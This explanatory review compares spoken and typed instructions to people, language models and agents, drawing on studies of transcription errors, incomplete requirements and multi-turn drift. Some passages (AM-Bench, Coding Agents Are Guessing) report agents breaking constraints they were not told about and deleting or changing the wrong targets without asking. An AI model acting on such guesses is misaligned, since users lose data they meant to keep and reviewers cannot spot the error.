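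The researchers warn against attributing these results to voice alone. The two interviewers ran on different models and had different interfaces. The voice interviewer also spoke aloud, and it and the respondent could interrupt each other. In a trial run, some respondents felt that it interrupted them while they were still thinking, which is the pressure not to pause that Clark and Brennan describe. The researchers had to adjust the timing.

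The groups also stopped being comparable after random assignment. Dropout was concentrated among people who had to use voice, and only 217 spoken interviews reached the final sample, compared with 354 typed ones. Of those who could choose, 72% chose text. Only 56% of voice users reported no problems giving answers, compared with 79% of text users. People who finished a spoken interview were probably more comfortable talking to a machine than those who gave up, and they may be more talkative in general. Still, dropout would have to be very selective to produce a gap this large by itself.

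### Telling someone how to build a pump

Interview answers and most letters aren't instructions, so the closest older evidence comes from Cohen's *The Pragmatics of Referring and the Modality of Communication* (1984), in which students told other students how to assemble a toy water pump. Andee Rubin had raised an objection like Biber's, that studies of "spoken" and "written" language usually change several things at once: whether people use their voices, whether they can interact, and whether they share a place and a time. To address this, Cohen assigned five pairs of students to each of five arrangements: face to face, telephone, linked keyboards, audiotape and written instructions. Telephone and keyboard pairs could both interact but couldn't see each other, so the main difference between them was voice.

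The instructors practiced on the pump the day before, without knowing how they would be communicating. They made 288 requests by telephone and 134 by keyboard. Requests to put something together were almost equal, at about 72 and 68, as one would expect with the same pump. Most of the gap came from requests to find a part or checks that the listener had found it, which speakers made about 101 times and typists about 13.

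Four of the five telephone instructors introduced most of the parts by asking the listener to find them, and none of the keyboard instructors did. A speaker would typically say there was "a little yellow piece of rubber", wait for an "OK", and then explain what to do with it, while a typist would write "fit the blue cap over the tub end" and leave the other student to work out that he had to find the cap first. Cohen called spoken instructions "finer-grained". The smaller steps probably also explain why speech has so many pronouns, because once both people have found the cap, the speaker can ask the listener to put "that" somewhere.

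The speakers made explicit what the typists left their partners to infer, which counts against the idea that speakers specify less. One typist asked for a quarter-inch "post" to go into "the loosely fitting hole", and the partner replied, "i don't understand what you mean". The typist then described the part properly, checked that the partner could see the next one before saying what to do with it, and returned to brisk commands once things were going well again. But the speakers' extra detail didn't obviously help. An analysis of the same experiment found no significant difference in how often people misunderstood each other by telephone and by keyboard.

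Many of the speakers' requests were also indirect. "There is a little yellow piece of rubber" is phrased as a statement, but the listener has to recognize it as a request to look for the piece. Speaking added steps to the instruction, but the listener had to infer the purpose of some of them.

Students who wrote instructions for someone to use later also often had the reader identify a part as a separate step, so this level of detail was not unique to speech. The terse instructions came from people typing to a partner who could type back. People may type to an agent in much the same way, and if so, the usual typed prompt is a rather low standard for spoken instructions to meet.

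Unlike a person dictating a long prompt, the telephone speakers had a listener. *The Effects of Interaction on Spoken Discourse* (Oviatt and Cohen, 1989) compared the telephone and keyboard pairs with the five instructors who recorded their instructions on tape for a student to play back later while building the pump. On the telephone, the listener confirmed something every 5.6 seconds, and asking for and giving confirmations took up 18% of the talk. The instructors on tape used about as many words, but they elaborated and repeated themselves more because nobody told them when a description was good enough.

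Instructors on tape also put things in a less helpful order. Telephone instructors usually described one part, then another, then how to join them. Those on tape often gave the action and then went on describing the part. One mentioned "the L-shaped clear plastic tube, another tube, there's an L-shaped one", which could leave a listener unsure whether that was one tube or two. Students working from tape took longer to build the pump than those on the telephone, and the more their instructor had elaborated, the longer they tended to take. The elaboration may not have caused the delay, because less able instructors may have both elaborated more and confused their students in other ways.

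Oviatt and Cohen thought that such repetition would cause trouble for computers too. A system that did not recognize a restated request would treat it as a request for a second action. They expected people to fall into the same habits with any machine that did not confirm promptly, even one that was only slow, because a slow response feels much like none. A live voice session could prevent this if the agent answers promptly and confirms only when it has understood.

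Students who heard spoken instructions, on tape or by telephone, finished about three times faster than those who read typed ones, although the spoken instructions had almost three times as many words. Those reading typed instructions had to wait while their partners typed, so the speed difference doesn't show that the spoken instructions were clearer.

These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only five pairs. The pump task also tolerates imprecise instructions unusually well, since the parts are on the table, they fit together in only a few ways, and the student can test the result in a tray of water. Few other experiments from the period help. Hauptmann and Rudnicky (1990), in *A Comparison of Speech and Typed Input*, compared voice and keyboard for entering strings of digits, which requires no composing. Oviatt and Cohen knew of only one study of speech, also by Hauptmann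 and Rudnicky, that had compared how people talk to machines with how they talk to each other.

### Saying more and specifying more

Extra words make an instruction more precise only if they settle something it had left open. Suppose the manager had talked a little longer: "So we've got all these old customer records, they've been piling up for years, and the search is really slow now, so can you clean those out, the old ones, but leave anything that's in dispute." This version has 36 words instead of 13, but it still doesn't give a date or specify whether to delete or archive the records. It adds that the search is slow, which might lead the agent to archive the records when the manager wants them deleted. "Delete customers with no order since the end of 2020, except those with an open contested invoice" settles both points in 17 words.

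Nystrand (1983) argued in *The Role of Context in Written Communication* that good composition depends on "knowing how and when to be explicit, not simply being explicit". For example, a tax text full of elaborations may clarify things for attorneys but only confuse taxpayers, who need the main idea first. By this standard, the telephone instructors did well because their listeners kept telling them when to be explicit, while the instructors on tape had to guess.

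There is fairly good evidence that people say more when they speak, and studies using a pump in the 1980s and an AI interviewer in the 2020s agree on this. The evidence on whether they specify more is much weaker and mixed. Speakers identified parts that typists took for granted, but they also repeated themselves and, in Gould's experiments, spent less time planning.

Gould's equal ratings measure effectiveness rather than precision, so although they seem to be the best evidence that the lost planning time does no harm, they don't show whether it makes letters less precise. A letter asking a supplier for "the usual order, as soon as you can manage" may strike a reader as clear and courteous, and it will probably work, because the supplier knows the usual order and can telephone if he doesn't. But a rater can't tell whether the sender meant to leave out one item this month. If the sender dictated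 the letter and forgot that exception because she planned for three minutes instead of eight, it would read just as well. To test precision, an experimenter would have to record beforehand what the sender wanted, give the letter to someone who would carry it out without asking questions, and compare the result with that record.

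## Whether spoken prompts get worse results from AI models

An experiment in Auckland comes fairly close to such a test. Riegel and colleagues' programming students typed prompts, spoke them, or did both to get working code from an AI model, and were then asked what they thought of typing and speaking. Automatic tests, set in advance, checked whether the code was correct. The model had instructions to return only code, so it carried out each prompt without asking what the student meant.

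### Typed and spoken prompts in a programming course

The 919 students were taking an introductory course in the programming language C in the second half of 2025. Each problem showed them sample inputs with the correct outputs, and they had to work out the rule and explain it in a prompt. After a warm-up, their prompts had to produce code to count the negative values in a list, add up its even values, and return the position of its last zero. They could switch between typing and speaking at any time.

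OpenAI's whisper-1 transcribed the students' speech, and students could edit the transcripts before sending them. The software's word error rate for English was below 5% in earlier benchmarks, but the platform did not configure it for programming terms. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then wrote the code.

The table shows the share of each group that got working code from their first prompt. The last row is a simple average over the three problems, calculated from the published figures.

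| Problem | Unedited voice | Edited voice | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative values | 35% of 51 | 38% of 26 | 52% of 830 |
| Add up the even values | 38% of 40 | 50% of 30 | 58% of 831 |
| Find the last zero | 31% of 35 | 26% of 35 | 36% of 830 |
| Plain average | 35% | 38% | 49% |

Riegel and colleagues compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of success are the share of people who succeed divided by the share who fail. For the first problem:

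unedited voice: 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54

typed: 0.52 / 0.48 = 1.08

odds ratio: 0.54 / 1.08 = 0.50

Students who sent unedited transcripts therefore had half the odds of success that typists had, though their success rate of 35% was about two thirds of the typists' 52%. On the second problem, the odds ratio was 0.43. On the third, where typists also did badly, the same calculation gives about 0.8, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

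The evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the first problem runs from 0.27 to 0.89, so the real disadvantage could be severe or slight. The researchers, who call the study exploratory, also tested three problems without correcting for the increased chance of a false positive. Their overall tests gave p values of 0.025 and 0.028 on the first two problems, and neither would meet the threshold of 0.017 set by the simplest correction.

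The students also chose their own method, with 813 only typing, 44 only speaking and 62 doing both. The analysis doesn't adjust for programming skill, so the results could be biased in either direction. Students who found it hard to write prompts may have been keener to try voice, which would make voice look worse than it is. But 17 students said they preferred typing because English wasn't their first language, and most of them worried about their accent. If many others felt the same, the students who spoke were those the software understood best, and the figures make voice look better than it is.

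### Whether editing closes the gap

Students who edited their transcripts did not do significantly worse than typists, but that doesn't show that the two groups did equally well. Prodfolks relies on this finding, and Riegel and colleagues suggest that students who edit may be just as likely to succeed. On the first problem, the odds ratio for edited voice was 0.57, hardly better than the 0.50 for unedited voice. Only the result for unedited voice was significant, mainly because 51 students sent unedited transcripts and only 26 edited theirs. The interval for edited voice, 0.26 to 1.27, is consistent with anything from a large disadvantage to a small advantage.

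Going by the plain averages, editing closes about 3 points of the 14-percentage-point gap between unedited voice and typing, and even that gain depends on the second problem. On the third problem, 9 of the 35 students who edited got working code at once, compared with 11 of the 35 who didn't. The researchers would have needed roughly 250 students who edited to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between edited voice and typing, and they had between 26 and 35.

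The comparison may still understate how much editing helps. People are more likely to edit a transcript with obvious errors, so the students who edited may have started with worse transcripts. But careful students may also edit more, and they would have done better anyway. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning which students have to edit.

### Longer prompts, fewer successes

Unedited voice prompts were about 21% longer than typed ones on the first problem, 7% longer on the second and 20% longer on the third, but they succeeded less often. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *Substance Beats Style*, a study of why beginners fail to get working code from language models. They found that the information in a prompt predicts success. Poor technical vocabulary was associated with failure but did not seem to cause it. A student who asks for "the place where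 the zero is, so the position in the list, where you find the zero" uses many words but doesn't specify which zero.

If vocabulary matters as little as Lucchetti and colleagues found, casual phrasing probably isn't why the spoken prompts did worse. The remaining possible explanations are missing information, misheard words, and differences between the students. The Auckland results don't separate these, but experiments in which a finished text is read aloud to the software can isolate the effect of misheard words.

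The experiment also did little to test the main argument for voice, that typing makes people leave things out. That argument concerns tasks that take several paragraphs to explain, but the typed prompts averaged between 183 and 227 characters, perhaps 40 words. Few people would leave out a requirement to avoid typing that much. One student who had only typed expected to use voice more for complicated code.

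A bad first prompt did these students little harm. Nearly all of them eventually solved each problem, and on the first problem those who started with unedited voice needed an average of 1.69 messages, compared with 1.71 for those who typed. But the message counts leave out some of the work of fixing bad code. On the second problem, half of the 30 students who edited a transcript failed at first, yet all 30 eventually succeeded, with an average of 1.23 messages. If everyone who failed had sent another prompt, the average would have been at least 1.5, so some of them must have reached working code without asking again, presumably by fixing it by hand, which the platform allowed.

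They knew the code needed fixing because it had failed a test. The wholesale manager has no test that would fail if her agent deleted the wrong customer, so the harm from an incomplete instruction depends on how her agent handles the missing information.

### What a missing requirement costs

Recent experiments on incomplete instructions to agents have used text. They measure how much omissions hurt the agent's performance, but not whether people omit more when speaking than when typing.

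The cost can be very large. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Given only the client's incomplete request and some project files, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every acceptance test on 6% of the tasks. With the complete requirements, it passed on 75%. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 71%. (When the models could question a simulated client before starting, they reached 49% and 39%.)

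Some of that gap comes from how the tests work. They start the software in a fixed way and require fixed inputs and outputs, so an agent could build something sensible and fail because it had guessed the wrong file format. A single failed test also fails the whole task. A real client might have accepted some of the software that failed, but hardly enough to explain a difference of almost 70 points.

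Results also depend a great deal on which part of the instruction is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred either the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent must not open). They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands), with three attempts at every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

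They counted a run as a success only if the agent both completed the task and complied with the constraints. With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77% of runs and almost always complied. Completion fell to 14% when the goal was missing and 21% when context was missing. When the constraints were missing, completion was 77.5%, slightly higher than with full instructions, but none of those 2,880 runs was a success.

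The study's design makes such a low score less surprising. An agent can follow an unstated rule only by luck or unusual caution, and the researchers had given it access to forbidden tools. Agents that stopped to ask a question also got no answer, which lowers the completion figures for missing goals. But the difference between missing goals and missing constraints matters to anyone reviewing the work. A job with a missing goal usually comes back unfinished, so the reviewer can see that something went wrong, while a job with a missing constraint comes back finished. If the manager forgets to add the constraint "but not the ones still in dispute", nothing about the cleaned-up database will look incomplete.

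Her other problem is the vague word "old". Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested references like this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting disused branches of a code repository. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would spread to systems other people relied on.

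When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and did nothing extra. That share fell to 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several things. Agents still acted in about 60% of runs with these ambiguous targets, compared with about 71% when the target was unique. Vagueness about the action did less harm, cutting the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared system as when it would stay contained. All of the agents ran without asking for approval, so the figures apply to agents that people leave to work alone. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

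A missing detail matters less if the agent can find it elsewhere. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cut the specifications of five coding tasks down to a user story, a short statement of who wants what and why. The agents' costs rose by about 30%, but the share of attempts that solved the task fell by only 1.9 points, with an interval from 7.4 points worse to 3.6 points better. The agents evidently recovered most of what they needed, probably by reading the existing code. The tasks came from popular open-source projects such as Django and scikit-learn, so the models may also have been trained on the solutions. The Upwork tasks involved new software, so the agents could not learn from existing code how the client wanted it to behave.

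The manager's instruction falls between these cases. Her agent can find the order dates in the database and may work out from them what "old" probably means. But it can't find out that the "disputed" column is out of date, because only people at the firm know that.

*RealSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on realistic requests, offers some support for talking at length. It advises users to state the desired behavior when they report a bug and the motivation when they ask for a new feature. Motivation is the kind of background that the Washington author thinks people trim when they type, and that a person thinking aloud tends to supply. The study did not test the strongest models, which may be better at inferring why somebody wants something.

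### Requirements that arrive in pieces

A rambling dictated prompt and a live voice session may contain the same facts, but in a live session the agent gets them a few at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether receiving information gradually affects models' performance. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one math problem, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, and only later said how fast he made snowballs, how many he needed and how fast they melted.

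Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when models received the instruction over several messages than when they received it all at once. Scores were lower even though a model in a conversation could try an answer after every message and needed only one to be right. Models often guessed the missing details early, wrote a full answer and kept building on it after the user supplied the correct details.

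The researchers also ran each instruction many times and compared a model's good runs with its bad ones, measuring unreliability as

unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

The good runs got only 16% worse when the instruction came in pieces, but unreliability more than doubled. After one successful conversation with such a model, a person would have little idea how the next would go.

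In one of their controls, a model that received all the pieces together, as a list of bullet points, kept about 95% of its original performance. The fragmented speech Chafe describes therefore need not be a problem for a model that gets all of it before starting work. This suggests that a long dictated prompt is safer than the same content spread over a conversation with an agent that starts work immediately.

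*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) gives a different explanation. The simulated users never objected when a model made a false assumption, so its responses drifted further from what they wanted. When the researchers added a component that rewrote the users' messages to make their intent clearer, performance recovered substantially. This suggests that real speakers would see a smaller drop in performance than the simulated users did if they noticed and corrected false assumptions. In a live voice session, they might have to notice them by listening.

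Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on later models and found a drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python programming tasks.

People also change their minds as they talk. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who added details, revised them and switched tasks, but always ended with a complete and correct request. GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on school math problems, a slightly larger drop than the older GPT 5.1 had. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the same bugs, largely because it used up its allowed actions searching the code. The test used only 50 bugs, so a six-point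 fall is three bugs, but the improvement from GPT 5.1 to GPT 5.5 is far too large to be chance.

A live session can also pick up speech that isn't an instruction. Jacobs and Kiesler (2025), in *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education*, recorded nine German ninth-graders using a spoken programming tutor that responded whenever it detected speech. Of 608 inputs, 205 were unintended, most often because a pupil was thinking aloud. The tutor could only reply with unwanted advice, but an agent with access to a customer database could take unwanted actions. If the case for voice is right, the people who think aloud most also have the most to gain from speaking.

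### Whether stronger models narrow the cost

Stronger models seem to lose less performance when the missing detail comes up later in the conversation, as the bug-fixing results show, and they can probably do more with what they find in the files. It is much less clear that they do better when someone knows the detail but hasn't said it or written it down.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but the fourth and fifth highest when averaged over the incomplete versions. When the constraints were missing, both models' completion rates were about six or seven percentage points higher than with full instructions, but they broke the unstated rules every time they completed a task. A reviewer who checked only whether the tasks were completed would have concluded that both models worked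 better with less information.

Ji and colleagues found something similar with a model that was more likely to act. In the same harness, DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in about half and often asked a question instead. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of fully correct results, at 36.8% of all runs, but it changed the wrong thing in another 31.8%. Both figures come from its tendency to pick a plausible target and go ahead. Somebody who tried the model a few times on easy requests would mostly see it succeed.

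Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between using a better model and giving better instructions. After questioning the client, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, passed 67% of the Upwork tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49%. Luna passed 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. With 100 tasks, the difference between 67% and 75% could be chance, so the safe conclusion is that complete requirements helped Luna about as much as replacing it with Astra. The researchers did not run Astra on the incomplete requests alone, so we don't know how much better than Luna it is at guessing missing requirements.

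Agents also seem to be weak at pointing out gaps they can't fill. *SLR-Eval* (2026) had agents review real proposals for software changes and compared their comments with the known faults. Omissions made up 58% of the faults, and agents did worst on them, meeting only 22.8% of the criteria on average. They were better at noticing ambiguities and contradictions in the text. An agent given the manager's instruction is therefore more likely to query "old" than to ask whether some customers should be exempt. If she never mentioned the disputes, a capable agent will probably choose a sensible cut-off date, delete the records and report how many it deleted, leaving her to remember the exception herself.

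## What transcription and automatic rewriting change in an instruction

Even if the manager remembers the exception and says it clearly, speech recognition or automatic rewriting can change her words so that the agent never receives it. To measure the effect of such changes, researchers have to hold the person's meaning fixed and vary only the text that reaches the model. The Auckland experiment couldn't do that because every student composed a different prompt.

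### One question in many versions

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) took written questions from six standard tests, three of school arithmetic, one of Python programming and two of multiple-choice questions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, restated each question as casual speech, with "um", "like" and false starts, and as prepared speech, as in a rehearsed talk. The researchers then imitated dictation tools by deleting the fillers from the casual version, tidying its wording while keeping the facts in order, or compressing the whole question into concise textbook form. Separately, they added typing errors to the original questions, such as a neighboring key or two swapped letters.

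Five open models, all small by current standards, answered every version. For each test, the researchers divided accuracy on the altered questions by accuracy on the originals, and then took the geometric mean of the six ratios:

relative change = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ × r₆)^(1/6) − 1

If models answered 70% of the original questions and 63% of the altered ones on every test, the relative change would be −10%. The last column below includes only the altered questions that a language model classified as equivalent to the original in meaning.

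| Version of the question | Relative change | Only questions judged unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Casual speech | −7.4% | −7.0% |
| Prepared speech | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| Casual speech, fillers deleted | −7.6% | −6.7% |
| Casual speech, tidied by Qwen | −7.0% | −5.5% |
| Casual speech, tidied by Llama | −8.1% | −6.4% |
| Casual speech, compressed | −24.1% | −14.9% |
| Average of the six voice versions | −9.7% | −7.4% |
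| Average of six kinds of typing error | −3.0% | −2.7% |

The average losses, 9.7% for voice and 3.0% for typing errors, make speaking look worse than it was. Four of the six voice versions are casual speech that software had rewritten, and compression alone accounts for much of the voice average. The two versions that software did not rewrite average a loss of about 5.8%. Prepared speech had a smaller loss than the worst typing error, a randomly replaced letter, which caused a 5.9% loss.

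Compression did so much harm partly because it changed the questions. The judge found that 73% of the compressed versions still asked the same question as the original, compared with 89% of the casual ones. The 14.9% figure excludes the changed questions, so it comes closer to measuring the difficulty that terse wording itself causes models. The 24.1% figure matters more to someone using a tool that compresses her prompts, because she needs an answer to the question she originally asked.

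Even the lower figure probably includes some questions whose meaning changed. The judge was the same small model that did most of the rewriting. The researchers read 20 failures on casual questions that the judge had passed and found that the meaning had changed in three.

### Why deleting the "ums" recovered nothing

Adding fillers to the original written questions lowered accuracy by 4.4%, but deleting them from the casual versions didn't help. Accuracy on the casual versions was 4.6 percentage points below the originals before the deletion and 4.8 points below afterwards, a difference well within chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that casual speech does harm in several ways, so removing one leaves the others.

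The most important of the other changes seems to be that casual speech runs facts together, so its sentences no longer show which ones are related. The original questions averaged 2.4 full stops and 2.2 commas, while the casual versions averaged 0.8 and 18.3. Deleting all punctuation and capitals from the original questions reduced performance by only 2.7%, so the missing full stops can't be the main problem.

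One arithmetic question involves two DVDs, already played 356 and 135 times, and includes the fact that "A DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks." In the original, this fact has a sentence to itself. The model applied the limit to each disc:

(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

In the casual version, the same fact came in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied a single limit to the pair:

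1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509

The arithmetic is right both times, but the second calculation solves a different problem. Of the 20 failures that the researchers read, 11 involved a fact that the model had dropped or applied to the wrong thing, and five involved the wrong final question. None was an arithmetic error. The manager would run the same risk by saying "delete the old ones, not the disputed ones, and the Hamburg ones too". A tool that cut her "ums" would not remove the ambiguity.

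The researchers also looked for one measure that would predict how much all these changes reduced accuracy. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Across 18 kinds of alteration, the share of a question's original tokens that was kept had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, while the share of new tokens had a correlation of only −0.28. Compression kept just 52% of the original tokens. Swapping words for others that sound alike, such as "weak" for "week", kept 99% and barely reduced accuracy. This helps explain why typing errors did less harm on average, since most of them leave most words unchanged.

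But token survival mainly measures how much the wording has changed. A rewrite that changes a lot has more chances to lose something important, but the measure is little help in detecting the loss of one particular word. If "not" becomes "note", twelve of the manager's thirteen words are intact and the disputed records are still in danger. The sound-alike test couldn't reveal much about this either, because it changed at most three words in a question and left number words alone.

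### Where the gap appeared

On arithmetic and programming, models scored about 6–7 percentage points lower on the voice versions than on the versions with typing errors, and they scored lower in all 20 combinations of model and test. The multiple-choice tests showed no measurable difference. Hu and colleagues attribute this to whether a model has to produce the answer or only select it. The researchers left the answer options unchanged, which probably helps a model that has misread the question. A model that arrives at 509 has reason to reread the question if 509 isn't among the options. On one of the two multiple-choice tests, models also had less accuracy to lose, because they answered only about a third of the original questions correctly. An agent cleaning up a database usually has to produce its answer without a list of acceptable results to check it against.

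Memorized wording can explain only a small part of the drop in scores. The models might also have done well on the originals because they had seen those exact words in training, but on a newly written set of similar arithmetic problems, the voice versions still lowered scores by 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 on the familiar set.

Reasoning before answering reduced the effect of typing errors much more than that of spoken phrasing. The researchers tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 arithmetic problems, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Random letter replacements lowered its score by 7.3 points without reasoning and not at all with it. With reasoning, the drop from casual speech shrank only from 6.4 points to 5.5, the drop from prepared speech stayed at 4.3, and the drop from compression grew from 27.0 to 33.5.

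Reasoning raised the model's accuracy on compressed questions from 51.7% to 54.9%, but the gap between these and the original questions widened because accuracy on the originals rose more, from 78.7% to 88.4%. On casual speech, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 82.9%, higher than on the originals without reasoning. A model that reasons longer can work out that "paoer" means "paper", but it can't recover a relationship that a rewrite has removed. With only 164 problems, one percentage point is fewer than two questions, so the change of about one point in the gap between casual speech and the originals could easily be chance.

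### What the simulation leaves out

This experiment used a small language model to imitate speech. It involved no audio, so it could not measure transcription errors. Despite the title, the researchers tested only single questions, not agents, and they did not include any of the strongest models. They warn against treating the sizes of the losses as estimates for a leading commercial assistant.

The experiment also can't show whether people say more or less when they speak. The imitation speaker was given the complete written question and told to preserve every number, name and quantity, so it had nothing to add and wasn't allowed to leave anything out.

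The typed questions in the comparison are also better written than what most people type to an agent. They are carefully composed test questions with a few wrong letters, whereas a hurried typist may also run facts together and leave the question until the end of a long sentence. The results therefore reflect the difference between careful and casual composition as much as the difference between typing and speaking.

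That matters less for the findings on rewriting, which compared different treatments of the same transcript. Hu and colleagues advise makers of dictation tools to remove fillers sparingly and not to restructure what the user said. GitHub's /refine command goes against some of this advice by grouping related points together. But the study didn't test any commercial tool, and its harshest rewriter was a small model told to be "as SHORT and DIRECT as possible". A stronger model with more cautious instructions would presumably lose less.

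### Rewriting that repairs

Some rewriting corrects speech recognition errors. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) transcribed questions about computer code read aloud by a synthetic voice. OpenAI's Whisper turned "realloc()", a command for resizing a block of memory, into "real lock open close parentheses", and "C editors" into "see editors". The team also lists "ask key" for ASCII and "a sink" for "async" among the typical errors.

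They then asked GPT-4o-mini to find and correct misheard programming terms. To measure the effect, they used each question to search a collection of code. The right piece of code was among the top five results for 92% of the original questions, 87% of the raw transcripts and 90% of the corrected ones.

This is consistent with the finding on compression. The correcting model only had to replace words that made no sense in a question about code with similar-sounding words that did. The task didn't require it to reorder the facts or shorten the question. A dictation tool could also correct words without reordering or shortening the text, although users can't easily tell whether a "polish" feature only corrects words.

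Search is also a lenient test of transcription, because it can succeed despite errors that would make an agent do the wrong thing. Havare and colleagues found that speech recognizers often garble "not in" and "is not" and lose the symbol for "not equal". A search for code that checks whether an item is in a list will return much the same results with or without the "not". But if a user tells an agent to delete every record "not in" a list and the transcript drops the "not", the agent will delete the records she wanted to keep.

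Automatic correction lowered the average word error rate across four Indian languages, but raised it from 46% to 57% for Tamil questions about Python. Weaker models were worse at correcting transcripts. In one Hindi question about software builds, the open model Qwen-30B replaced "build" with "bootloader". Because "bootloader" is a real technical term, a reader skimming the prompt could easily accept it.

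### Real voices

Spoken prompts can also work less well than written ones when a model processes the audio directly. For *Do What I Say*, Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded 19 people reading prompts aloud in 11 languages, then gave two open models either the recordings or the same words in writing. Written prompts worked better when the model had to reply in text. With Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken prompts lowered the average score for translation quality from 81 to 71, though summaries hardly changed. Phi-4 Multimodal sometimes failed completely. When asked to transcribe recordings, it had an average word error rate of 332% with spoken prompts and 17% with written ones. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.) Spoken and written prompts worked about equally well when the model had to reply in speech.

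Informal and very short prompts did worst overall. When summarizing written texts, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 46.0 with plainly worded prompts and 38.6 with informal ones. Those averages include both written and spoken prompts, which supports the suspicion that casual wording causes some of the harm people attribute to voice.

Züfle and colleagues attribute the gap to the models rather than the recordings, because Whisper could transcribe the prompts with an overall word error rate of 12.7%. This is rather weak support, since Whisper got about one word in eight wrong, and the error rate was 26% for Dutch, one of the languages where spoken prompts did much worse.

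People reading a script also don't change their minds halfway through. Two experiments have tested self-corrections on a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech and GPT-4o responds to the transcript, with nearly opposite results. In *VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a synthetic voice asked one trivia question, withdrew it and asked another, and the pipeline kept 99% of its usual accuracy. It kept 83% when speech contained repeated sounds and words.

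*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded 12 people asking voice agents to do things such as book flights and change payment settings. A combination of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 45% of all tasks, but only 3 of the 17 (17.6%) in which the speaker made a self-correction. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, completed 10 of those 17 (58.8%). With so few recordings, these two percentages are imprecise.

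Timing is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Liu's pipeline received the whole recording before it answered, while Lin's worked live. In one of Lin's recordings, a traveler changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Whisper had finalized "Rome" before the correction arrived, so the correction never reached GPT-4o. Gemini Live 3.1, which processes sound directly, made the same mistake because it started its search 2.3 seconds before the traveler finished speaking. Only GPT-Realtime got the whole task right. Booking flights is also harder than answering trivia, which may account for some of the difference.

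Plain dictation has an advantage over a live agent when the speaker corrects herself. If the manager says "before 2020, no, sorry, 2021" and sends the transcript when she has finished, the agent receives the mistake and the correction together. A live agent may already have started working with 2020 before it receives the correction.

In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on Lin's recordings. Gemini-3.5 Flash completed 65% of all tasks and GPT-Realtime 61%, but they give no separate figure for self-corrections. In their own system, a voice model talks to the user and sends a written transcript to a second model that does the work, so a doubtful tone of voice doesn't reach the second model. When they changed only the system's built-in speech recognition, replacing it with a more accurate version,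 the score on synthetic requests that needed several different actions at once rose from 55% to 61%.

Comparisons of whole voice agents with text agents are harder to interpret. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 278 customer-service tasks, with simulated customers. GPT-5 completed 85% by text. Voice agents completed 31–51% when the customer had a clear American voice, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. But GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% by text, close to the best voice agent's 51%. Much of the gap may therefore come from voice agents having to reply quickly, which leaves them little time to reason.

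Raters examined 91 failures and found that 26 began with an agent's transcription error and 29 with its faulty logic. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even after the customer had spelled them out, and then couldn't confirm the customer's identity or do anything else.

### Average accuracy and the one wrong word

The best recognizers now make very few errors on standard recordings. StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR reached a word error rate of 1.7% on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported rates of 2.3% for the leader and 4.2% for Whisper Large v3 on an earlier version of the index. These systems transcribe complete recordings, and live transcription can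 be much less accurate. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 11.9% for the weakest live system it compared. A three-minute dictation of 450 words would contain about 8 errors at 1.7% and about 54 at 11.9%.

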